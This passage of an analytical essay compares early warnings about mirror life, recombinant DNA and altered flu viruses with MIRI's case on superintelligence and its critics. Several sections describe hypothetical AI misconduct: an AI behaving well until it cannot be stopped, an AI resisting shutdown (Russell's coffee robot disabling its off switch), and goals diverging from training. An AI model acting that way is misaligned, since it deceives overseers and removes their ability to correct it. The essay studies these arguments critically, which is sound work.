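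Official action has been slower than discussion. Scientists have held international meetings on mirror life, most recently in Singapore in September 2026. Kz24.news also reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of possibly catastrophic consequences. A footnote to the list of forbidden results in the US policy of July 2026 bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. No government had passed a law against such research when the Chinese report appeared in September.

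It is also unclear where a prohibition should begin. Research on mirror molecules and on building ordinary cells from scratch would bring a mirror cell closer, but much of it also has good uses. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which of this research to restrict. A ban on only the final step, making a mirror cell, would be easy to accept now, but it might leave a later laboratory needing little further work to break it.

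### Warnings before and after investment

In all three cases biologists identified a danger before it had harmed anyone, but the cases differed in how much people had already invested in the work. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" warned of the danger when the technology was still a decade or more away. Berg's group issued its warning after the technique worked but before it had led to products. The bird flu dispute began after the altered viruses had been made, and the people with the most to lose from a ban were also the leading experts on the benefits of the research.

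The first estimate of the risk from recombinant DNA was too high, since decades of routine use have shown that most of the work is safe. But the 1974 letter was right about some experiments. Its list included making germs more toxic or more resistant to drugs, which is among the work the United States refuses to fund in 2026. For altered flu viruses, two competent calculations of the risk differ by a factor of many millions or more, and a decade without a known escape is only enough evidence to distinguish between the most extreme values. The risk estimate for mirror bacteria doesn't include a number that could be checked.

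All three warnings changed what people did. Berg's letter stopped experiments within weeks, and the researchers who warned about mirror life at least stopped their own. The flu researchers also paused, but they resumed work with the central disagreement unresolved. The government's later restrictions followed laboratory accidents and a pandemic.

The 1974 moratorium held for seven months, when breaking it would have brought a scientist little except disapproval. The commitment on mirror life has held since 2024 under even easier conditions, because nobody can yet make the organism. As Collingridge's dilemma describes, restraint is easier early in a technology's development, so these successes are weak evidence of what scientists would do if a mirror cell were a year away and a rival laboratory were close to making one.

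## From existential risk to AGI: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Some of the scientists who warned about mirror life had hoped to create it, and the best-known early warning about AGI also came from someone who had wanted to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He had assumed that a far more intelligent mind would also be morally better. He came to doubt this, and in 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design for an AI with benevolent goals. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and it now campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

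### The argument in seven steps

Yudkowsky made the case for concentrating on AGI in two chapters that he drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. One chapter is about errors in human judgment. The other is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He did not set the argument out as a list, but together the chapters support this one:

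1. Existential risks matter more than other problems, because everything humanity could become depends on its survival. (A value judgment, plus an empirical assumption about how long humanity could last.)
2. People judge these risks badly. (Empirical.)
3. People can learn to reason better. (Empirical.)
4. An AI that can improve itself could quickly become far more intelligent than people. (Empirical.)
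5. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be fatal. (Empirical.)
6. A superintelligence with the right goals could remove most of the other risks. (Empirical.)
7. Making sure that the first superintelligence has the right goals therefore comes before work on other risks. (The conclusion.)

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) drew on decades of psychological experiments to show that people judge such risks badly. In one, people answered 1,000 questions in total by giving a range that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. About 20 of the right answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Asking for a best guess first makes the ranges narrower still, because people start from the guess and do not move far enough from it. Rasmussen's reactor team had questioned experts in this way, which may help explain why the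 Lewis committee thought its error bands too narrow. In another experiment, people offered about $80 each to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and about $88 to save 200,000.

There was less evidence that people can learn to do better. After feedback and a long explanation of overconfidence, the share of one group's estimated ranges that missed the true value fell from 34% to 19%, when 2% would have been ideal. In another experiment, telling people to avoid hindsight bias made no difference. Yudkowsky also warned that people who learn about biases may look for them only in their opponents' arguments, and so become slower to change their own minds. As an example of bad forecasting, he cited his own earlier estimate of a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018. By 2006 he thought this estimate was gibberish.

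The remaining premises concern machines that nobody had built. Yudkowsky (2006) admitted that AI offered neither accident statistics nor a well-confirmed theory to calculate from, and thought this made the danger more worrying. His case for rapid self-improvement rests on feedback. Suppose that each improvement to an AI enables it to find $k$ further improvements of the same size. If $k$ is below 1, one improvement eventually leads to a total of

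$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

This total is 10 when $k$ is 0.9 and 100 when $k$ is 0.99. When $k$ is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky compared this threshold to that of a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in the number of neutrons determines whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing. Researchers might therefore see slow progress for years and then a sudden jump.

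Nobody knows what $k$ is. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question online in 2008. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that spread from one team to another, so that no single AI would leap ahead of the others. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) still treated the returns on self-improvement as an open question. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasizes the time that each round of improvement takes. If a round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, however large the gain from each. In the most extreme models, growth becomes infinite at a definite date, which requires the length of each round to shrink towards zero. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only that AI improve faster than people can respond, which is possible even if rounds don't shrink in this way.

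He argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be fatal even if it hated no one. Possible minds vary far more than human minds do, so a superintelligence need not share any human value. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more matter and energy, which people need to stay alive. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman et al., 2010) added that an unsafe AI might behave well until nobody could stop it. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". But this is much weaker than the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because developers do not pick an AI's goals at random. Most of the disagreement is about the engineering question of how closely a superintelligence's goals will match the ones its developers tried to give it.

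The sixth premise explains why AGI should take priority over other dangers. In an invented example, superintelligence has a 50% chance of ending humanity and advanced nanotechnology has a 10% chance, but a superintelligence with the right goals would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence arrives first, the chance of surviving both is 50%. If nanotechnology arrives first, people must survive it without a superintelligence's help and then face AI, so the chance is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Yudkowsky preferred AI to arrive first for this reason. But if researchers could use the extra time to cut the risk from AI to 20%, nanotechnology arriving first would be safer, because the chance of surviving both would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

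### Thorstad's model

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the first step by examining two beliefs that often go together, that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. For the level of risk, he cites Toby Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100 and uses 20% per century as a round figure. In his simplest model, the first belief gives no support to the second, although it seems to.

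Let each century that humanity survives be worth $v$, and let the risk of extinction be $r$ in every century for ever. Humanity survives one century with probability $1-r$, two with probability $(1-r)^2$, and so on. The expected value of the future is

$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots$$

Each term is the previous one multiplied by $1-r$. The sum of such a series is its first term divided by one minus the multiplier, and $1-(1-r)=r$, so

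$$V = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from $1-r$ to $1-r+fr$, an increase of $fr$. Survival is worth $v$ for this century plus $V$ for everything afterwards, because the survivors have the same prospects that people have now:

$$v + \frac{v(1-r)}{r} = \frac{v}{r}$$

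The gain is the increase in the chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth:

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The risk $r$ cancels out, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 1%. Even removing it completely is worth only one century, which is a great deal but not astronomical. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the future being protected. The expected value of that future is 99 centuries at a risk of 1% and only four at 20%.

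*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that under a range of other assumptions, a high risk makes reducing that risk less valuable. For example, if civilisation improves steadily, so that the second century is worth $2v$ and the third $3v$, the gain becomes $fv/r$. Cutting the risk by a tenth is then worth ten centuries at the present level if the risk is 1%, and half a century if it is 20%.

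The usual reply is that humanity may be passing through a dangerous period, after which the risk will be very low. If the period ends with this century and the later risk is $q$ per century, survival is worth $v/q$ and the gain is $frv/q$. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century. The unit is the value of one century.

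| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1 in 100 per century | Later risk of 1 in 10,000 per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 200 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 3 |

The very large values return only if the risk falls soon and by a large amount, which Thorstad doubts will happen. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* discusses one model of such a fall that has to assume safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast. Settling other planets would help against some dangers but, according to a *Summary* of his argument, probably not against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

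Superintelligence with the right goals is a better candidate for ending the dangerous period, and people who work on AI risk often have it in mind. It could in principle watch for new dangers as long as civilisation lasts. Yudkowsky expected success with AI to help solve nearly any other problem, and Yudkowsky and colleagues included long-term nuclear risks among those problems. This reply may well be correct, but it makes the first step of the argument depend on the later ones. People who doubt that a superintelligence can be aligned then have a reason to doubt both that AGI should take priority and that existential risk has astronomical importance. The reply also doesn't single out AI as the danger to work on. If safety is a century away, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone before then is as valuable as preventing an equally likely disaster from AI.

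### Teaching people to reason

Yudkowsky ended his chapter on biases by asking for a curriculum for students of existential risk, then wrote much of one himself. From 2006 he published hundreds of essays on probability, belief and error, first on a blog he shared with Hanson and from 2009 on LessWrong, the site he founded. The essays drew many of their readers into work on AI risk. In 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of the institute, began teaching similar skills in multi-day workshops. Participants learned, for example, to imagine that a plan had failed and then ask what had probably gone wrong.

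CFAR described itself as neutral between causes until December 2016, when it decided to focus its work on AI risk. *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* links to two posts about the change, dated 3 and 12 December. Zolayvar (2016) posted a description of the change for comment in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*. CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon struggled to find the right words for the change and suggested "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk."

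Some supporters objected, and at least one stopped donating. They feared that teachers who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would discover and teach only methods that led to the same worry. Others replied that CFAR was small, that it had always hoped to produce people who could solve the world's largest problems, and that anyone who wanted a neutral organisation could start one. These replies reasonably defend how CFAR spent its money, but they do not answer the objection. Graduates of a course may worry more about AI because they have learned to reason better or because they have joined a group of people who worry about it.

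There is little evidence that the workshops improved anyone's judgment. CFAR surveyed more than a hundred participants before a workshop and again about a year later, and found modest improvements in measures such as life satisfaction and emotional stability. The participants rated themselves, and CFAR had no comparison group. Feeling better is also weak evidence that a person estimates risks more accurately.

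Better evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from 2011 with funding from an American intelligence agency. They gave randomly chosen forecasters less than an hour of training in probability, and over the following year those forecasters were roughly 6% to 11% more accurate than an untrained group. This supports the claim that people can learn to reason better. But the questions were about events in the following months, so the forecasters could practice and see how they had done, which nobody can do with forecasts about superintelligence.

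### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong. He did not recommend donating to the institute and thought its work might even increase the danger.

At the time, the institute hoped to write an AI's goals in mathematical form and prove that they would stay the same as the AI rewrote itself. Karnofsky thought that an AI designed to maximise such a goal would be extraordinarily dangerous however careful its designers were, because a small mistake in an untested theory could be fatal. Ord and his co-authors had raised a similar worry about the safety arguments for colliders.

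The institute did not claim that it could prove an AI safe in every respect. Yudkowsky and colleagues had said that nobody could guarantee the results of an AI's actions, but that inspecting its code might show what it was trying to do. Inspecting a chess program, for instance, can show that it searches for winning positions, but not whether it will win. Neither side's argument in this exchange fits how AI is now built. Companies train neural networks on huge amounts of data, and nobody can find a goal by reading through the resulting numbers. Yudkowsky had feared this in 2006, when he warned that neural networks were opaque and that the field might end up with powerful techniques it could not make safe. But in 2010 the institute suspected that AI would need new insight more than better hardware, and much of the progress since then has come from training larger networks with more computing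 power.

Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked AI tools, which would be safer than agents. A tool works out an answer and displays it, as Google Maps calculates a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal and carries them out. He thought that people could build AGI as a tool and use it to solve hard problems, including the problem of making agents safe.

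Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that a tool AI would be less safe than it sounded. Google Maps works because people already know what makes a route good. A system that plans how to cure a disease has to choose which of countless plans to display, which requires an accurate model of what people want. People also can't check a plan well if they don't understand it. Other writers added that a company whose AI waited for human approval would lose to a rival whose AI acted without it.

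Each side was partly right. The first widely used language models were close to what Karnofsky had described, since they answered questions and left people to act on the answers. They showed that a system could have broad abilities without pursuing goals of its own. But developers soon connected the same models to web browsers and other software, because customers would pay more for finished work than for advice. By 2026 companies were selling agents that could work for hours with little supervision. This shift from tools to agents happened mainly for commercial reasons, not because of the technical difficulty that Yudkowsky had emphasised.

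Karnofsky also complained that the institute's scenario required too many things to be true at once. Yudkowsky gave the same warning in his own chapter on biases, where he wrote that people overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90% likely, will all happen. If the events are independent, that chance is only 48%. The institute could answer that several routes lead to disaster, and that even a much smaller chance would justify its work. Some of the scenario is also less speculative than in 2012, because general-purpose AI agents now exist. Other parts have not happened, such as a single AI suddenly leaving the rest behind. Several companies have instead stayed fairly close to one another for years, as Hanson would have expected.

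Karnofsky also criticised the institute as an organisation. He saw few achievements that an outsider could check, and thought that its record did not support its belief in its own superior rationality. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, accepted much of this and described changes to its management. Karnofsky later moved towards the institute's view of AI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* explains that the subject looked worth investigating because the stakes were high and it seemed neglected. In 2016 Karnofsky made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy gave the institute a grant that year despite strong reservations about its research.

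### From mathematics to a campaign

From about 2013 the institute concentrated on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would behave. One problem was how an AI could trust a more capable successor that it designed. Ideally, the AI would prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove this about itself. In the simplest designs, each successor must therefore reason in a weaker system than its maker, so an AI that rewrote itself many times would run out of systems it could trust.

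Another problem was how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. An AI that values a goal has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. If its designers reward it for being switched off, it has a reason to make them switch it off. The institute's researchers examined several solutions in 2015 and found that none fully worked.

The institute's most admired result, in 2016, was a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as market prices, which should not allow any trader with a practical strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

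None of this gave companies a way to control the neural networks they were training. In 2017 the institute started a second line of research and kept most of it secret in case the results helped somebody build AGI. At the end of 2020 it announced that this work had not made enough progress to continue. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the institute would now put policy and public communication first.

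By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt to the training of powerful AI, and he hoped that people would use the time to enhance human intelligence. This reversed two of the institute's earlier judgments. In 2010 he and his colleagues had thought that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce, because AI promised large benefits and a competitive advantage. In 2006 he had argued against waiting for scientists to enhance human intelligence, since the wait could be fatal. His essays rightly recommend giving up a failing plan, but the obstacles that made a treaty look hard to enforce in 2010 remain, and losing hope in research does not reduce them.

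### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. The book applies the claim about wrong goals to neural networks. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well in training, but many different goals could produce the same good behaviour, so the system may pursue something else once it has options it lacked in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who use contraception. They also argue that developers will get only one try, because methods tested on AI too weak to take over must work the first time on AI that could. They want an international treaty to stop the work.

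Critics, including the philosopher William MacAskill, replied that evolution is a poor comparison, since developers can examine a system throughout its training and correct it. They also doubted that there would be only one try, because if AI improves gradually, each generation provides evidence about the next and may help people check it. This continues Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate about how quickly AI would improve.

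The critics seem right that the title claims more certainty than the evidence allows. In 2006 Yudkowsky suggested that when experts say "a million to one" without statistics or a well-confirmed model, the real odds are probably nearer twenty to one. By that rule, even his firmest prediction should leave about a 5% chance that he is wrong, and his critics would put the chance much higher. But even if the comparison with evolution is weak, training may still fail to give an AI the goals its developers intended. The critics also rely on methods that nobody has tried on a superintelligence.

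### The warnings and the founders of AGI companies

Some people who took the danger seriously concluded that they should build AGI themselves. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, had spoken at the institute's annual conference. In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis used the conference to meet Peter Thiel, an investor who also funded the institute, and Thiel became one of their first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays. He also invested in DeepMind and later led the first large funding round for Anthropic.

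OpenAI provides the most direct evidence. Early in 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he told Elon Musk by email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and called him "critical in the decision to start openai".

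This evidence varies in quality. Altman wrote the email privately, before the company existed, although he was trying to win over a rich man who already feared Google's AI. His 2023 remark was partly a tease, and founders have an interest in describing their ambition as a precaution. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI when they met Thiel. From 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, large technology companies had ample commercial reasons to invest. The field probably would not have stayed small without the warnings. They probably did bring money and talented people into AGI companies earlier than would otherwise have happened, though nobody can say how many years earlier.

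Yudkowsky thought that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances, but his 2008 argument gave little reason not to launch it. He concluded that the first superintelligence must have the right goals, but didn't specify who should build it. People who believe that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and who trust themselves more than their rivals, can accept all seven steps of the argument and still start a company to build it. The institute had once planned to build it for much the same reason.

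### What the early warning achieved

Yudkowsky identified the danger early, more than fifteen years before companies sold AI agents to the public. Nobody knows whether he has estimated its size correctly, because the forecasts tested so far concern how AI would develop, not whether a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

The warning helped to create a field of research and attract hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. It also encouraged some of the companies that the institute now wants governments to restrain. For most of its history the institute asked for research into safe AI rather than a halt like the one in Berg's letter, and a company could pay for such research while racing to build AGI.

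The institute has kept to its priority even when that meant giving up its plan to build AGI, withholding results and dropping the mathematics for which it was best known. However, it had no product or investors to lose, while the founders who had accepted its warning soon had both. OpenAI began as a non-profit so that the need to make money would not distort its work. In 2019 its leaders decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing and created a for-profit arm to raise the money.

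## Critics of rationalist reasoning about risk: Cremer and Kemp, Deutsch, and Pinker

Yudkowsky's argument for putting AGI first persuaded donors, researchers and founders, but critics objected to the way of reasoning behind it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk at research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, thought that the field had hidden contested moral beliefs in its definitions. The physicist David Deutsch rejects long-range forecasts of disaster in general, and the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that forecasts of doom from AI rest on a misunderstanding of intelligence.

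### Values inside a definition

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp used the term "techno-utopian approach" for the ideas on which Bostrom and others founded the study of existential risk. They traced these ideas to three moral beliefs. Transhumanists value the chance to become something beyond human, with longer lives, sharper minds and more pleasure. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, regardless of who enjoys it, so adding happy people can be as good as making existing people happier. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, the best choice is the one with the best expected effect on the far future.

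Combining these beliefs produces enormous numbers. One low estimate is $10^{16}$ future people even if humanity never leaves the Earth, and Bostrom's highest figure, for simulated minds spread through space, is $10^{58}$. If possible people count as much as living people, these totals dominate the expected-value calculation, so evidence about a particular danger hardly affects the result.

Bostrom's later definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest possible control over nature. A humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would therefore fall in the same category as one that died in a nuclear war next year. In the revised book version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) doubt that many people would accept this. A defender can answer that two outcomes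 may share a category without being equally bad. This answer works for someone who calculates expected value and can give each outcome its own value, but it fails under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, because the rule counts every such catastrophe simply as a failure.

Cremer and Kemp also argued that few people hold these beliefs. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp admitted that an unpopular belief can be right, but they thought it risky to let a small group, based mostly at a few elite universities and dependent on a few rich donors, rely on one disputed theory in a matter that affects everyone. By their count, Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on risks from AI by December 2021. That month Cremer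 wrote that the two had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, partly because of disagreement about whether it would cost them and their institutions funding.

One reply is that a person can reject all three beliefs and still give a high priority to preventing extinction. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made this case in 2023 using ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If a $100 billion programme lowered the chance of all 340 million Americans dying by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 340,000 lives in expectation, without counting any future people. That is about $300,000 per life, and American agencies commonly value a life at more than $10 million when they write safety rules.

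Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction. Their objection therefore weakens the case for focusing on AGI mainly where that case multiplies tiny probabilities by the value of vast futures. Many people who worry about AI do not think the probability is tiny. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and rationalist blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

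### Dangerous remedies

Almost any remedy can look justified if almost everything is at stake. Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the chance that a remedy does more harm than good. Bostrom had already been willing to accept force against a state that refused to join restrictions on nanotechnology. In *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs.

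Suppose such a strike has a one-in-ten chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, which means 100 million expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the strike is expected to save more lives than it takes only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone can easily believe it does, but someone who puts the whole danger at 1% cannot. If the more worried person is wrong, the strike still carries 100 million expected deaths.

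Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro described a similar problem in 1994. A country able to deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one toward it, and because large impacts are so rare, misuse might be the greater danger.

Doing nothing can be fatal too, and response risk is no easier to estimate than the original danger. Some sweeping recommendations, such as an agreement not to make mirror bacteria, are also cheap and peaceful. Still, anyone who calculates the benefit of an emergency measure should include the chance that the emergency is imaginary, because that can greatly change the result, as the arithmetic above shows.

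Cremer and Kemp still want people to reason about catastrophe in advance, but they want researchers to state their moral assumptions and to study how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be. They also want the field to borrow from disaster research, where analysts ask what the hazard is, who is exposed to it and what makes those people vulnerable. For example, a volcanic eruption that dims the sun for years would kill far fewer people in a world with large food stores. This approach is close to Wildavsky's resilience, since being less vulnerable helps against many hazards at once. It helps less against a hostile superintelligence, which would look for whatever vulnerability remained.

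### Who should judge the risk

Their other main proposal is wider participation, through surveys of what people value and through organised public deliberation. But a larger group need not estimate risks better. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows when it will. Suppose that 101 people vote on whether a technology is dangerous, and that each has an independent chance $p$ of being right. The majority is right with probability

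$$P = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{101-k}$$

This is about 84% when $p$ is 55%, but only 16% when $p$ is 45%. Adding voters makes a group much more reliable if its members are slightly informed, and much less reliable if they are slightly misinformed. Most people have no basis for an opinion on whether mirror bacteria could evade the immune system, for example, and nobody knows whether their $p$ would be above or below 50%.

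The theorem is a reason not to let the public set probabilities, but much of the proposal is about values. Expertise in particle physics does not help anyone decide how many expected deaths a collider is worth. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who considered recombinant DNA in 1976 relied on scientists for the facts and reached a moderate decision. Outsiders may also notice an interest that experts overlook, as Posner, a judge, did with the Brookhaven panel.

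The question of expertise came up again in the autumn of 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for treating the people who build AI as the natural authorities on its dangers, which lets the industry set the terms of the debate. Other critics suspect the companies of warning about extinction to promote their products. Alexander answers that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in AI. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but sincere people who read and fund one another could still have made the same mistake.

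### Deutsch on prophecy

Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, has an objection that would apply however many people took part. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which claims knowledge that nobody can yet have. The core of the argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper:

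1. The future of a civilisation depends heavily on what people will discover.
2. Nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance, because knowing it would mean having already made it.
3. So nobody can predict the future of a civilisation, and Deutsch adds that nobody can give it a probability either.

One of his examples is colour television. In the 1970s he heard that it could not last, because the screens used the element europium to make red light and known reserves would run out after a few hundred million more sets. The reserve estimate may have been sound, but engineers later invented screens that work in a different way, which nobody could have foreseen by studying europium.

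Deutsch applies the argument to the British astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation a 50% chance of surviving the twenty-first century. The odds in Russian roulette follow from the number of bullets and chambers, but nothing comparable fixes the odds for a civilisation, because its fate depends on ideas that people do not yet have. Deutsch thinks such forecasts also lean towards pessimism, since people can see their present problems but not the future solutions.

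Deutsch's argument still allows a good deal of foresight. The physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere were predicting in his sense, because no later invention could change how fast hot air loses energy. The warning about mirror bacteria is also mostly prediction, since it mainly concerns what they would do if somebody made them. An estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction this century is much closer to what he calls prophecy, because people will respond to the danger with new ideas, and the AI might have new ideas too.

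Deutsch's conclusion still seems too strong. People who don't know the solution to a problem can sometimes foresee that somebody will find it. In 2022 Alexander expected larger language models to stop making certain elementary mistakes, and they did, although he could not have built such a model. Deutsch could reply that a trend without an explanation may end at any time. This is true, but it is a reason to give wide ranges rather than no estimate.

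Deutsch wants people to solve problems faster instead of forecasting. His "principle of optimism" is that all evils result from a lack of knowledge. He argues that many past societies collapsed because they did not know how to make antibiotics, grow more food or defend themselves, and that slowing down would leave ours with less knowledge and wealth to deal with unforeseen dangers. He does not make an exception for AGI. In a 2012 essay for Aeon, he argued that an AGI would be a person, and that the struggle between good and evil ideas would continue whatever hardware they ran on.

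But if people cannot predict what they will discover, they cannot be sure of discovering a remedy in time. Deutsch largely accepts this. He criticises "blind optimism" and calls his own optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". His principle implies that a solution is possible, but not that people will find it before a catastrophe.

Moving faster therefore needs its own justification, which depends on the source of the danger. An asteroid's arrival date is fixed, so learning faster can only help, but faster research also brings dangerous technologies sooner. Suppose that at the present pace researchers will create such a technology in 20 years and a defence against it in 25. Doubling the speed of all research shortens these times to 10 and 12.5 years. This cuts the dangerous period from five years to two and a half, but eliminating it requires speeding up the defence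 more than the danger. Choosing which research to favour requires some forecast of where it will lead.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials. If the urn contains a technology that destroys any civilisation that invents it, inventing faster means finding it sooner. Deutsch could reply that a civilisation that stops inventing will eventually face a danger it cannot handle. They may both be right, in which case the order of discoveries matters more than the speed of progress.

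Deutsch comes closest of these critics to rejecting deliberate reasoning about catastrophe, but he rejects only long-range forecasting and relies on explicit argument and criticism for everything else.

### Intelligence and the wish for power

Pinker shares much of this optimism but argues more from history and psychology. In the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he wrote that warnings of disaster can themselves cause harm. American fears of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles drove an arms race, and fear of weapons that Iraq did not have helped justify the 2003 invasion. These are good examples of what Cremer and Kemp later called response risk.

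Pinker thought that people who feared AI confused intelligence with a wish to dominate. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not supply the end itself. Evolution gave people both intelligence and ambition, but engineers have no reason to build ambition into a machine. He also found it odd to imagine an AI clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. He expected engineers to build safety into AI as they do into bridges, a comparison he took from the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

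Russell was an awkward ally for Pinker, since he thinks AI could be catastrophic if companies keep building it the way they do now. *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* reports that Émile Torres, a writer on existential risk who then published as Phil Torres, accused Pinker of attacking "a small village of straw men" and ignoring the best arguments on the other side.

One of those arguments is instrumental convergence, Yudkowsky's point that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Readers who commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* said Pinker did not answer it when he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Staying switched on also helps achieve almost any goal. In Russell's example, a robot that values only fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even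 though it has no lust for domination.

Pinker can answer that no sensible engineer would give a machine a single goal and unlimited means. He considers balancing several aims and understanding requests in context to be part of intelligence. Language models are some evidence for this view, because they interpret ordinary requests well. An AI now seems less likely to cover the Earth in paperclip factories through a misunderstanding. But an AI could understand what people want without wanting it too, as a successful swindler does.

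### Long chains of argument

Pinker extended his complaint from AI to the rationalists' whole style of argument. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as writing that they begin with a few assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another". He thought they had lost touch with evolutionary biology, psychology, the history of technology and real AI.

Yudkowsky had given much the same warning himself, and arithmetic supports it up to a point. Five steps, each 70% likely given those before it, have only a 17% chance ($0.7^5$) of all being true. But a disaster might happen in more than one way. With three independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is

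$$1-(1-0.7^5)^3 \approx 42\%$$

The routes are unlikely to be independent. All of them might require that AGI arrives, that it pursues goals and that the goals are wrong. If they share these three steps and differ only in the last two, the chance is

$$0.7^3 \times \left(1-(1-0.7^2)^3\right) \approx 30\%$$

To judge how probable an argument's conclusion is, one needs to know how its steps connect and whether 70% is a fair figure for each, as well as how many steps there are. Pinker's worry about the 70% figure seems justified, because nobody has failure records like those Rasmussen had for his valves. Reassuring arguments also have several steps. Pinker's comparison with bridges holds only if developers test for the right dangers, the tests find them, and companies act on the results before they release a product.

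### The letters of 2026

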